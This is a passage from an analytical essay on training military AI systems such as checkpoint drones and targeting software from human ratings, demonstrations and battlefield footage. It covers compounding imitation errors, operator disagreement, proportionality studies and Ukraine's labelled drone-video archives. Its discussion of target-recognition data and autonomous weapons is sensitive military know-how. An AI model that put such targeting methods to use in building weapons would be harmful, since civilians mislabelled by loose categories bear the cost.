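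When a learning algorithm treats a trainer's scores as fixed quantities, praise can even discourage the behaviour it was meant to reinforce. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER, the forerunner of Deep TAMER, to teach the TurtleBot to stay still when it could see a ball. The trainer gave many rewards in quick succession, which the computer added into one large score. The trainer then taught the robot to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward. That single reward was much smaller than the score the model had learned to predict, so it lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

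Under COACH, any positive score strengthens the behaviour. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but its trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

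Events on the road can also change an operator's standards. After an attack at the bend, the sergeant may want faster reports and start marking down ten-second looks. Engineers could at least record the date and the policy version in use with each rating, so that they don't pool scores given against different standards.

### Small errors that lead somewhere new

In behaviour cloning, one error can lead to more, even if the road and the sergeant's standards stay the same. Suppose the drone has learned to copy her flights and errs in 1% of the situations she recorded. If errors didn't affect later steps, a run of 100 steps (ten seconds of flight) would contain one mistake on average. But an error may leave the truck at the edge of the picture, where her demonstrations include few examples of recovery, so another error becomes more likely.

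In the worst case, the drone gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has made its first mistake by step t is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding up these chances over all the steps gives the expected number of mistakes.

| Length of run | Expected mistakes if each is isolated | Expected mistakes if the drone never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 steps | 0.2 | 2.0 |
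| 100 steps | 1 | 37 |

Doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps roughly quadruples the mistakes in the last column. The growth slows later because a run of 100 steps can't contain more than 100 mistakes.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. If a policy errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert demonstrated, it can make up to εT² more mistakes than the expert over a task of T steps. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that limit is 100 extra mistakes, or one per step, so a low error rate on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee a low one over the whole run. This is the worst case, and a drone that drifts only slightly and was trained on some recoveries will do much better.

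*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) addresses this problem with DAgger, the labelling method that Ross and colleagues later used on a real drone. After several rounds of flying, labelling and retraining, the training set covers the situations that the drone's own mistakes produce. If the drone then errs 1% of the time in those situations and can recover from each mistake within a few steps, its total error grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than the square of the length.

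In the paper, DAgger was tested on two video games. A human expert supplied the correct actions in the racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied them in *Super Mario Bros.* A program can label any number of situations without getting tired, but if labelling a ten-minute flight takes the sergeant 50 minutes, ten rounds would take her more than eight hours.

DAgger also requires the drone to fly while it still makes mistakes, so that someone can label the results. A mistake may destroy a drone over a training range, but a false report over the checkpoint may get a farmer shot. The labels cover only the situations that the drone reached on the roads where it flew, so if attackers change their methods, the engineers need new flights and new labels.

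### Opponents, radio links and staff

Attackers who learn that the drone flags covered pickup trucks will switch to other vehicles. The policy will then watch the wrong vehicles, even though every label in the training set may have been correct when the sergeant gave it. Adding more labels from before the switch would only make the policy more confident in the wrong choices.

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out a US Army Research Laboratory research agenda for command and control, the work of directing forces from a headquarters, in changing conditions. It proposes that staff guide planning software with instructions, corrections and ratings during an operation. Commanders might have minutes or days to decide, so the timing of a single button press matters less than it does for a drone. The paper reports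 no experiments, but it describes frankly how far existing methods fall short.

Opponents' intentions are unknown and, according to the agenda, current methods do not reliably identify what drives other agents' decisions or handle changes in their behaviour. Communications may be jammed or intermittent, whereas research on planning with limited communication has mostly assumed simpler restrictions, such as a fixed time delay or a radio that reaches only nearby units. Lost communication also skews the training data. If the enemy jams the radio before an attack, the sergeant's corrections will come mostly from quiet days, and few will cover attacks, when the drone most needs guidance.

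The people giving feedback also change. Madison and colleagues note that most methods learn from one person, or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one, and that many assume all the feedback is available at the start. They want software that keeps working if suddenly only two people are available and some expertise is missing, and they hope it will retain knowledge when staff rotate. That would help a new sergeant who has never seen the road, but the software may also retain her predecessor's outdated assumptions about it. Madison and colleagues expect small applications within about five years and more advanced ones by 2040.

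Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a team whose members learn from each other as conditions change. Equations represent a human planner and a decision-support program, and no people took part. The program's competence, A, changes at the rate

dA/dt = α₂F − β₂σ

where F is the feedback from the human, σ is the volatility of the environment, and α₂ and β₂ set the strength of each effect. Competence holds steady when F = β₂σ/α₂, so twice the volatility requires twice the feedback just to stand still. If the feedback stops, competence falls even though nobody has altered the program, because the world has moved away from what it learned.

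The simulated team had an hour to plan an imaginary cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city, which risked cutting hospital data links. The authority delegated to the program changed at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × volatility

The starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 give a rate of +0.18, so the program's authority rose at first. For about 30 minutes both partners learned and trusted each other more. Then trust collapsed faster than the model's controls could reduce the program's autonomy, and the program's authority fell steeply. A score that weighed military advantage against civilian harm was positive for only 44% of the hour. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a failure to meet the legal standard, which would force the team to delay, re-plan or abort.

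They count it in the model's favour that autonomy is withdrawn under uncertainty, as doctrine would expect. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the last term of the equation subtracts authority whenever volatility is high. The 44% follows from the equations and the chosen starting values, so we can learn little from it about a real headquarters. The decay term is more useful, because an armed force could measure it by testing an unchanged model on new footage every month and recording how quickly its accuracy falls.

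### Freeze the system or let it learn?

Engineers can respond to that decay by freezing the policy after training, so that the version in the field is the one they tested, or by letting it keep learning in use. Madison and colleagues leave the choice open for command systems. A frozen policy is easier to test and to investigate after an accident, but an opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it until the next update. A policy that learns in use might correct the weakness sooner. However, it would also learn from mistimed presses and shifting standards with no engineer checking the result, and an opponent could train it to respond wrongly by sending harmless decoys past it.

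Learning in use also complicates a weapon's legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. If a weapon stops learning before it is deployed, lawyers can rely on tests of the version that will be used. If it keeps learning, they also have to consider everything it might learn from events nobody can list in advance.

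Many legal scholars therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. If a review covered only what the weapon had already learned, the weapon might have been fighting in an unreviewed way for weeks. Each review would also have to cover anything the weapon could plausibly learn before the next one, which is feasible only if engineers limit what it can learn. For example, they might let it learn to aim further ahead of a moving target, but not to fire with civilians closer than the original review allowed. If a hundred drones each learn from their own experience, each may need a separate review.

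The American directive calls for a new senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially. When updates are large and occasional, officials know when to check whether a change is substantial, but a system that changes slightly every day may become a very different weapon without any single change that would obviously prompt a check.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* and test it on robot delivery and self-driving tasks. Their system has four levels of autonomy: a human performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it, or is not involved. The system learns from approvals and overrides how much help it needs in each situation, and it must ask a human for permission before trying a level it is not yet allowed to use. A reviewer would find it easier to set limits on that kind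 of learning than on a change in how a weapon recognises targets. But when a human is supervising, the system also learns from the absence of an override, which is even harder to interpret when the radio link is failing.

### How quickly do armed forces retrain?

The clearest recent figures for how fast a system can be updated come from the US Navy's Project AMMO, which trains underwater drones to recognise mines. Reuters (2026) reported in May that the Navy had awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million, and that the company's software could teach the drones new types of mine in days. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims that the project cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. If one stage follows the other, a new model reaches the drones in 12 days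 instead of 18 months. Elsewhere the company says the time fell from six months to a few days. These are the supplier's own figures for speed, and they don't show how much better the drones became at finding mines.

Mine-hunting also suits fast retraining because whether an object is a mine is a question of fact, and the Navy can often send something to check. Retraining the checkpoint drone in six days would help much less if nobody had checked what was under the tarpaulins.

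Lockheed Martin, which makes the Aegis combat system for warships, similarly claims in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* that machine learning and automated testing have cut a process that took months to days or even hours. There is less public evidence on flying drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reported in March 2026 that Ukraine now offers its allies constantly updated battlefield data for training drone software, but this does not show how often a fielded drone gets a new model. In July, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning, which suggests that it is not yet routine.

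The Navy retrains a model and then deploys the new version, an approach between freezing the model permanently and letting it learn in the field. This still requires a connection. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, the chief executive of Scaleout, which trains models across scattered military units, explains that a cut-off unit keeps using its last approved model and stores its data until the link returns. During a long period of jamming, the model on the drone over the road would stay frozen even if nobody had planned it.

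## How far do operators differ in their judgements?

A training set for the checkpoint drone would combine the sergeant's judgements with those of other operators, some of whom would have pressed a different button on the same clip. One operator may be better at recognising a launcher tube. Another may have been tired, and would answer differently tomorrow. Two more may see the truck equally well but consistently disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Engineers can reduce differences in skill by training the operators, and can average out a tired operator's mistakes by asking again. When operators have lasting differences in values, somebody with the authority to set a standard has to decide.

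Nearly all the evidence on how much people differ comes from studies that used photographs, sonar images or questionnaires and did not train a machine on the answers. The exception is a study of simulated games.

### Why operators need to see the same clip twice

Suppose the sergeant reports a truck, and a corporal who watches the same clip moves on. Skill, scatter or values could explain it. The engineers could slip the clip into another batch a few weeks later, when neither of them remembers it. If the sergeant reverses a quarter of her answers, some of her disagreement with the corporal is scatter in her own judgement. If both repeat nearly all their answers, the difference between them is stable. (An attack in the meantime could change their standards, so the engineers shouldn't wait too long.)

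To tell differences in skill from differences in values, the engineers also need clips of trucks that somebody later searched. Suppose they have enough of these clips to work out how often each of three operators reports each kind of truck.

| | Reports armed trucks | Reports harmless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | 90% | 40% |
| Corporal | 60% | 10% |
| Private | 75% | 40% |

Psychologists analyse such figures with signal detection theory. They assume that each clip gives the operator an impression of danger, that these impressions follow a bell curve for each kind of truck, and that the operator reports any truck above a personal threshold. Skill is then the distance between the two curves:

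d′ = z(share of armed trucks reported) − z(share of harmless trucks reported)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The sergeant scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and the corporal 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. They tell armed trucks from harmless ones equally well, but the sergeant reports on weaker suspicion. The private scores only 0.93. More practice might help the private, but it would not remove the difference between the sergeant's and the corporal's reports.

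Operators' thresholds can differ consistently even when their values are the same. For example, a corporal may believe that armed trucks are rarer on a road than a sergeant does. Asking both how likely a truck is to be armed, before they press a button, would show whether they disagree about facts or values.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of clips to which two people give the same label, but it flatters them when most trucks are harmless. Two analysts who never looked at the screen and nearly always marked "no threat" would agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

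κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two analysts label 100 clips. The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of clips they label the same way. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share they would be expected to label the same way if each had used the same number of each label but assigned them at random.

| | Analyst B: threat | Analyst B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: threat | 10 | 10 | 20 |
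| Analyst A: no threat | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 clips, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would mark "threat" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of clips and "no threat" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so pₑ is 0.71. Kappa is 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

On a quieter road, each analyst might mark only eight clips as threats, with just one marked by both. They would then agree on 86 clips, slightly more than before, but kappa would fall to 0.05. A contractor could truthfully report 86% agreement, even though the drone would learn almost nothing reliable about threats from these labels.

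Engineers can also calculate kappa between one analyst's two passes through the same clips. If Analyst A's two passes have a kappa of only 0.5, a kappa of 0.48 between her and a colleague gives little reason to think that the two have different standards.

### Judgements of fact

Trained people disagree even about how to identify physical objects. In *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca (1966) tested US Army trainees who were about to graduate as image interpreters, in three experiments of 32 to 36 people each. Working in teams of two, each trainee searched half of the aerial photographs of field manoeuvres for military targets, then checked their teammate's half. The checker could accept an identification, change it, reject the object as a target, or add a target that the teammate had missed.

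When the researchers counted only the targets that both teammates accepted, the results were more accurate but less complete than when the checker had the last word. This difference indicates that disagreements were not rare. When teammates could talk before the researchers counted the agreed targets, the results regained much of the missing completeness and lost little accuracy, so some of the disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out.

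The trainees also rated their confidence in each identification, to show which ones needed checking, but they could judge their own work only to a limited extent. If that holds for drone operators, confidence scores stored with their labels will be a weak guide to which labels are wrong.

These experiments are sixty years old and used trainees, so their scores would be a poor estimate for analysts watching drone video today. Kappa is also unsuited to this kind of search, because it requires a count of the cases in which both people found nothing, and a photograph has no definite number of places where a target might have been.

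Comparing operators works better when they all label the same areas. McGwire (1992), in *Analyst Variability in Labeling of Unsupervised Classifications*, had civilian analysts label satellite images of two areas of southern California and compared their labels with a map made from aerial photographs. The study used kappa to measure each analyst's agreement with the map, and therefore accuracy. The analysts differed significantly in most cases, and some did consistently better than others in a given area, which points to lasting differences in skill. Analysts with greater knowledge did not predictably get better results, so a commander who chose raters by their credentials might choose badly.

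There is similar evidence for mine-hunting. Barrett (2012), in *Development of a human performance model as a baseline*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, observed operators looking for changes in sonar images with varying amounts of clutter. The images' physical properties predicted the operators' performance only roughly, and he had to include differences in personal proficiency to get a close fit. The seabed matters too. *Human in the Loop for Autonomous Underwater Threat Recognition* (2019) used sonar images from real mine-hunting exercises off Belgium, mapped how difficult each stretch of seabed was, and divided the images between operators and software accordingly. Agreement measured over smooth sand would therefore be a poor predictor of agreement over rocks.

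People who count animals from the air also disagree, and Converse, Lippitt and colleagues (2025) warn that disagreement between skilled observers may make models trained on their labels unstable. They score each observer against the most common label in the group. This is a sensible way to find careless observers when nobody can go back and count the animals, but it also lowers the score of an observer who noticed something everyone else missed.

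### The ability to teach a machine

A good operator may not be a good trainer. The best evidence on how trainers differ comes from GUIDE, the experiment in which people moved a mouse to rate a program as it played. Before the games, Zhang and colleagues gave their fifty participants six short tests, which included clicking when the screen changed colour, predicting the path of a moving ball, mentally rotating and fitting shapes, and recognising a maze from a video of something moving through it.

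The 15 people with the highest test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. In the maze games, their agents performed closer to agents trained on a detailed reward handwritten by the researchers. Zhang and colleagues picked these 15 by their test scores, not their agents' results, so the gap does not come only from selecting the best agents afterwards. Overall, scores on the shape puzzles best predicted how well people's agents performed. In the game of chasing a moving opponent, people with faster reflexes also tended to train better agents.

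The strength of the link is unclear. The paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which must be a mistake, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The researchers also do not report asking anyone to train the same game twice. Reinforcement learning involves much luck, so one successful agent is weak evidence that its trainer would succeed again.

The software may also explain some of the difference. In the maze games, it used the same one-second allowance for everyone's reaction time, which the researchers had chosen by trying it themselves. A participant who took a second and a half to react would have rated the wrong moments, however good her judgement. The researchers suspect this is why faster reactions helped in the chase. If so, measuring each person's delay and adjusting for it could make some apparently poor trainers much better.

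In all three games, everyone had the same goal, such as finding the treasure quickly. The results are therefore about trainers' skill, and don't show how agents would turn out if their trainers wanted different things.

### Judgements of law and value

Officers and scholars differ far more when they have to say how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack. International humanitarian law forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested whether experts apply this principle of proportionality consistently. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

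*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the scenario that every participant read. A country was fighting off an unjust invasion, and its forces could attack the enemy's general headquarters, which had great strategic value, or a fairly small air base, one of three. Both targets were beside crowded neighbourhoods, and there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could allow no civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say they couldn't give a reasoned answer.

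Among those who named a maximum, the answers were as follows, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| | Enemy headquarters: median | Small air base: median |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

A quarter of these officers would have allowed 30 deaths or fewer at the headquarters, and another quarter 200 or more. A few gave very large numbers, which pulled the officers' mean up to 11,448. The figures understate the disagreement because they leave out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number". Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters.

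The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), which reports an earlier experiment on targeted killings, likewise found that the judgements of 331 legal experts responded to the relevant facts.

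The answers differed by nationality, but an academic's field and an officer's combat experience made little difference. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than the others and agreed less among themselves. Statman and colleagues suggest that the higher numbers explain part of the wider spread, because people become less sensitive to differences between quantities as the quantities grow. They therefore divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and set 1 as the highest ratio they would accept. Every ratio exceeded this limit, from 1.15 for non-American academics judging the headquarters to 5.43 for American officers judging the same target.

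Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes what the experts failed to supply as a missing coefficient (Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*). In symbols,

permitted deaths = k × V

where V is the military value of the target and k is the number of civilian deaths that a unit of value can justify. An officer who answers 200 may have a k four times as large as one who answers 50. Or they may share the same k, while the first thinks that losing its headquarters would hurt the enemy four times as much. The scenario left room for this, since it told participants that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the study, lists differing estimates of military advantage among the likely causes of the spread, along with conflicting moral intuitions and the vagueness of the rule.

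In real cases, operators can also be wrong about what is on the ground. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* attributes some civilian casualties to decision-makers who misunderstood the intelligence or how certain it was. Two commanders with the same k could therefore issue different orders if one had misread a report.

Nobody in the experiment judged the same case twice, so some of the spread may also come from inconsistency in each person's answers. An officer who wrote 50 on Monday might have written 100 on Thursday. The results fit the premise of DARPA's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (2022), that two seasoned leaders may decide differently in the same situation, but they can't show that each would decide the same way again. There is some sign of lasting differences among the public. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views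 on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes survey experiments, by a team including Statman, that tested whether the political divide reflects particular wars or a deeper psychological difference.

No one seems to have published a replication of the proportionality experiment with officers. In another reply to the experiment, Amichai Cohen argues that it focuses on the wrong part of the law. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and civilians are protected mainly by the duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. He notes that the few convictions by international courts for disproportionate attacks involved failures to take precautions and were never based on the number of deaths alone. If he is right, developers who want lawful behaviour should record whether an officer took those steps, which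 an investigator can often check, and pay less attention to the number of deaths the officer would accept.

### How much risk will soldiers accept?

Soldiers also disagree about whether a machine should make such decisions at all. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, for the US Army's armaments laboratory. Of the 88 who answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, some would never use one. Others would accept one if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and engage by itself. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and finding targets.

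In a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. They wanted at least 60%, and the averages were between 70% and 80%. By the same arithmetic as for reporting a truck, a soldier who acts only above 70% treats a wrongful attack as 2.3 times as bad as a failure to attack, and one who waits for 80% treats it as 4 times as bad. Some respondents to the open questions wanted 100% accuracy in recognising civilians and friendly forces, which no real system could reliably achieve.

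The calculation works only if soldiers believe the confidence figure. Many probably don't, since they also asked for the system's record of successes and failures in similar missions. A soldier who thinks the figure is inflated may demand 80%, even though he would accept 60% if he trusted it. The survey collected little information about respondents' backgrounds, so it can't show whether the cautious ones had more experience or different values.

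The survey also cannot show what these soldiers would do under fire. They had time to think, nobody was in danger, and most of the questions concerned imaginary weapons. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that soldiers who feel threatened tend to use force more readily than they would have approved of when calm. If so, soldiers would appear more restrained in their questionnaire answers than in their recorded combat decisions. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about particular systems they have used, and also running laboratory experiments. Even then, the armed forces would have to decide whether soldiers' calm answers or their decisions under fire were the better guide for a machine.

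### When does disagreement mean error?

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong. The two analysts disagreed on 15 of 100 clips, so if each truck either was or was not a threat, they made at least 15 mistakes between them. We cannot tell from the labels who made each mistake. They may have made more than 15, because both may be wrong about some of the 85 clips on which they agree. Agreement is still useful evidence when people tend to make different mistakes, as Doten and colleagues found when they counted only the targets that both teammates accepted.

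The inference fails when the record contains operators' actions instead of their beliefs, because two operators who agree on the odds may choose different actions without either making a factual mistake. An engineer who assigns each operator an error rate, as researchers do when they simulate crowds of raters, assumes that one action was correct.

Statman and colleagues accept that no experiment can establish whether a value judgement is true, but they argue that reliability requires reasonable agreement, and that experts who can't reach it can't claim to know the answer. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) conclude that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding.

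Their argument is strong if the law sets one maximum, or a narrow range. But "excessive" may leave a commander some discretion, so 50 and 100 deaths could both be lawful answers for the same target. Experts tend to agree about extreme cases, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage. Between those extremes, an officer's unusual answer is not necessarily an error, and a developer who corrects it towards the average is making a policy choice.

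A separate argument for consistency is that a civilian's safety shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty. This is a good reason to adopt a common standard, but it supports a standard of 200 deaths as much as one of 30.

We can sometimes show that a value judgement is faulty without knowing the right answer, because it changes with something irrelevant. Statman and colleagues varied the order of the two targets, whether the attack lay in the past or the future, and whether participants first saw a figure of 30 deaths. They report that these details influenced academics and the public but not officers. The evidence is weak, because none of the effects in their regression is significant at the usual 5% level. A stronger test would be to give the same officers the same cases twice, changing only such details. This could reveal errors even if all the officers agreed.

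Agreement on values can come from shared training. The Israeli officers agreed with one another more closely than the Americans did, and allowed fewer civilian deaths. A developer looking for consistent labels would prefer the Israeli officers' judgements, but the experiment doesn't show that those judgements were closer to the right answer.

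## What do systems inherit from operators' records and mistakes?

Agreement between operators does not reveal the mistakes they share, and a system trained on their records will learn those mistakes along with their skill. The largest known set of such records is footage from Ukraine's drone crews, which companies use to train software that recognises targets. The footage comes from real drones, many of them weapons. The experiments on whether a machine can outperform its teachers, however, used video games and simulated robots.

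### Ukraine's drone footage

In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that Ukrainian and foreign companies could train AI models on the army's footage. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), he described millions of still frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, each annotated to mark and name the objects in it. The platform, Avengers Labs, comes from the team behind DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share what they see on the battlefield. Most of the frames also come from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

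Ukrainian companies can apply if they are not under sanctions, do no business in Russia or the occupied territories, and have no owners or managers with Russian ties. About 30 already use the platform, according to *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of a *New York Times* report. They pay nothing, but must license any software they develop to the Ukrainian army. Kramer explains in *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models* that they can use the videos to train models but cannot keep the footage.

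Britain is the first foreign government to gain access to Ukraine's AI training platform. In September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

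In June, Enabled Intelligence, a private data-labelling company in Virginia, added Ukrainian drone footage to the library it provides to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, would not disclose where the footage came from, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

The figures for this material are hard to compare. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) measures the footage behind the March announcement in hours. The Japan Times (2024) gave an earlier figure for OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, citing The Defense Post, counts objects.

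| Claim | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Annotated frames in Avengers Labs | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Over 5 million | Videos in Avengers Labs | UNIAN, after the *New York Times* |
| Over 6 million | Recorded objects in Avengers Labs | Channel 24, after The Defense Post |
| Over 2 million hours | Footage on the portal opened in March 2026 | Ritters |
| 2 million hours | OCHI's archive in December 2024 | OCHI's founder, in The Japan Times |
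| Over 500,000 hours | Enabled Intelligence's collection | Its chief executive, in DefenseScoop |

The ministry runs the platform, so "frames" is probably correct rather than "videos". The difference is large, since five million frames would last only about 56 hours at 25 frames a second. The figure of two million hours is also doubtful for the portal, because both accounts convert it to 228 years and the older one describes a different archive. If the figure is right, very little of the footage has labels. At one frame per second, two million hours would contain 7.2 billion frames, and five million is 0.07% of that.

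The ministry does not say who annotates its frames. Enabled Intelligence sells labelling as a service, so its own staff presumably labelled its footage. It also holds a contract worth up to $708 million to label imagery for America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Kant describes the Ukrainian labels as validated, but he gave DefenseScoop no figure for how often the annotators agreed. A developer who builds drone software for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model. Others in the industry described battlefield data as very uneven and scattered across units.

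### What the footage leaves out

The cameras record in daylight and infrared. Kramer describes footage of surveillance, attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and the last-second reactions of people under attack, such as drivers who swerve and soldiers who jump aside or shoot at the drone. Engineers can use such footage to train software to recognise a tank in snow and to follow a target that dodges. The footage also shows some outcomes, though an explosion shows only that the drone hit something. Neither the ministry nor the British government mentions the pilots' control inputs when describing the data. Without those inputs, engineers cannot use the footage for behaviour cloning.

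Archives usually omit the pilots' reasons and doubts as well. If a pilot follows a truck for a minute and turns away because she has seen a child in the cab, the archive will probably contain only a minute of surveillance. Attacks that pilots decided against are the best evidence of their restraint, but they are the hardest to find in an archive organised by target.

The ministry's published list of targets includes tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and enemy drones. It does not include civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law protects. The dataset may contain unpublished labels for these groups. If it does not, a program trained on it has only one label for both a soldier who is shooting and one who is surrendering.

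### Which events reach the record

Crews fly where commanders expect the enemy and film whatever looks suspicious, which casts doubt on Kant's claim to DefenseScoop that his footage covers every kind of weather, terrain and unpredictable scenario. Some footage is also more likely to survive than the rest. Kramer reports that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail, because of jamming or because the target is beyond radio range. The video reaches the pilot by radio too, so the failures probably leave shorter and poorer recordings. Ukraine also gives units points for hits they can prove on video, which they can exchange for equipment, so crews have less reason to save footage of a run they broke off.

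Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the drone's checkpoint in a month. Of the 200 covered pickups, 20 carry weapons, as do 16 of the other 800 vehicles. The sergeant reports every covered pickup and nothing else, and a patrol searches whatever she reports. The record then shows weapons in 20 vehicles, all of them covered pickups. If the engineers count every unsearched vehicle as harmless, the drone will learn to ignore the kinds of vehicle that carried 16 of the 36 loads of weapons. It will also seem to miss nothing when the engineers test it on the next month's record, because the patrol will again have searched only covered pickups.

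Random searches would help where another year of similar footage would not. If the patrol searched 100 of the other 800 vehicles at random, it would find two armed ones on average, with about a 12% chance of finding none. Armies can do this at a checkpoint, but they cannot attack vehicles at random to learn which ones their pilots were wrong to spare.

Selection also makes targets look more common than they are, so a detector seems more reliable than it would be in use. The ministry claims that its software finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, and the head of a company that trained a model on the platform claimed under 5% false detections during training. These figures describe different systems, and the second could mean several things, but they can illustrate the effect in a hypothetical detector that flags 70% of armed vehicles and 5% of harmless ones. In test footage where half the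 vehicles are armed, 93% of its reports would be correct. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is armed, only 12% of its reports would be correct, and soldiers at a checkpoint there would soon start ignoring them.

### What does the label mean?

Random labelling mistakes mostly lower a program's confidence, but a poor definition can change its answer, even when annotators apply it carefully. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of tanks as trucks, at random. Under the logarithmic loss, the program does best by giving "tank" a probability of 0.9, so its first choice is still right. But if their definition leads them to consistently label ambulances with radio antennas as command vehicles, the program does best by labelling them that way too.

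An annotator's category on Avengers Labs can become an instruction to a weapon. Developers choose footage from a menu that includes tanks in winter and trucks at night. According to UNIAN, "tanks" can then become a menu option on the finished weapon, which a soldier selects before launching a drone that searches for a target by itself. Most AI-equipped drones still need a pilot to confirm the target, though both Ukraine and Russia have used a few fully autonomous ones. "Tank" is a fairly safe category, but "truck" is not, because a truck may be carrying bread rather than shells.

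Categories can also be reused in places where they mean something else. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a trial that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, meant to protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". A developer might reasonably treat an unknown person approaching a position at the front as an enemy, but someone approaching a British base may be there to protest.

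The most disputed example of a loose label comes from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to score residents by how likely they were to be militants. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the system would have learned to treat the way these workers communicate as a sign of militancy, making it more likely to mark other civilians.

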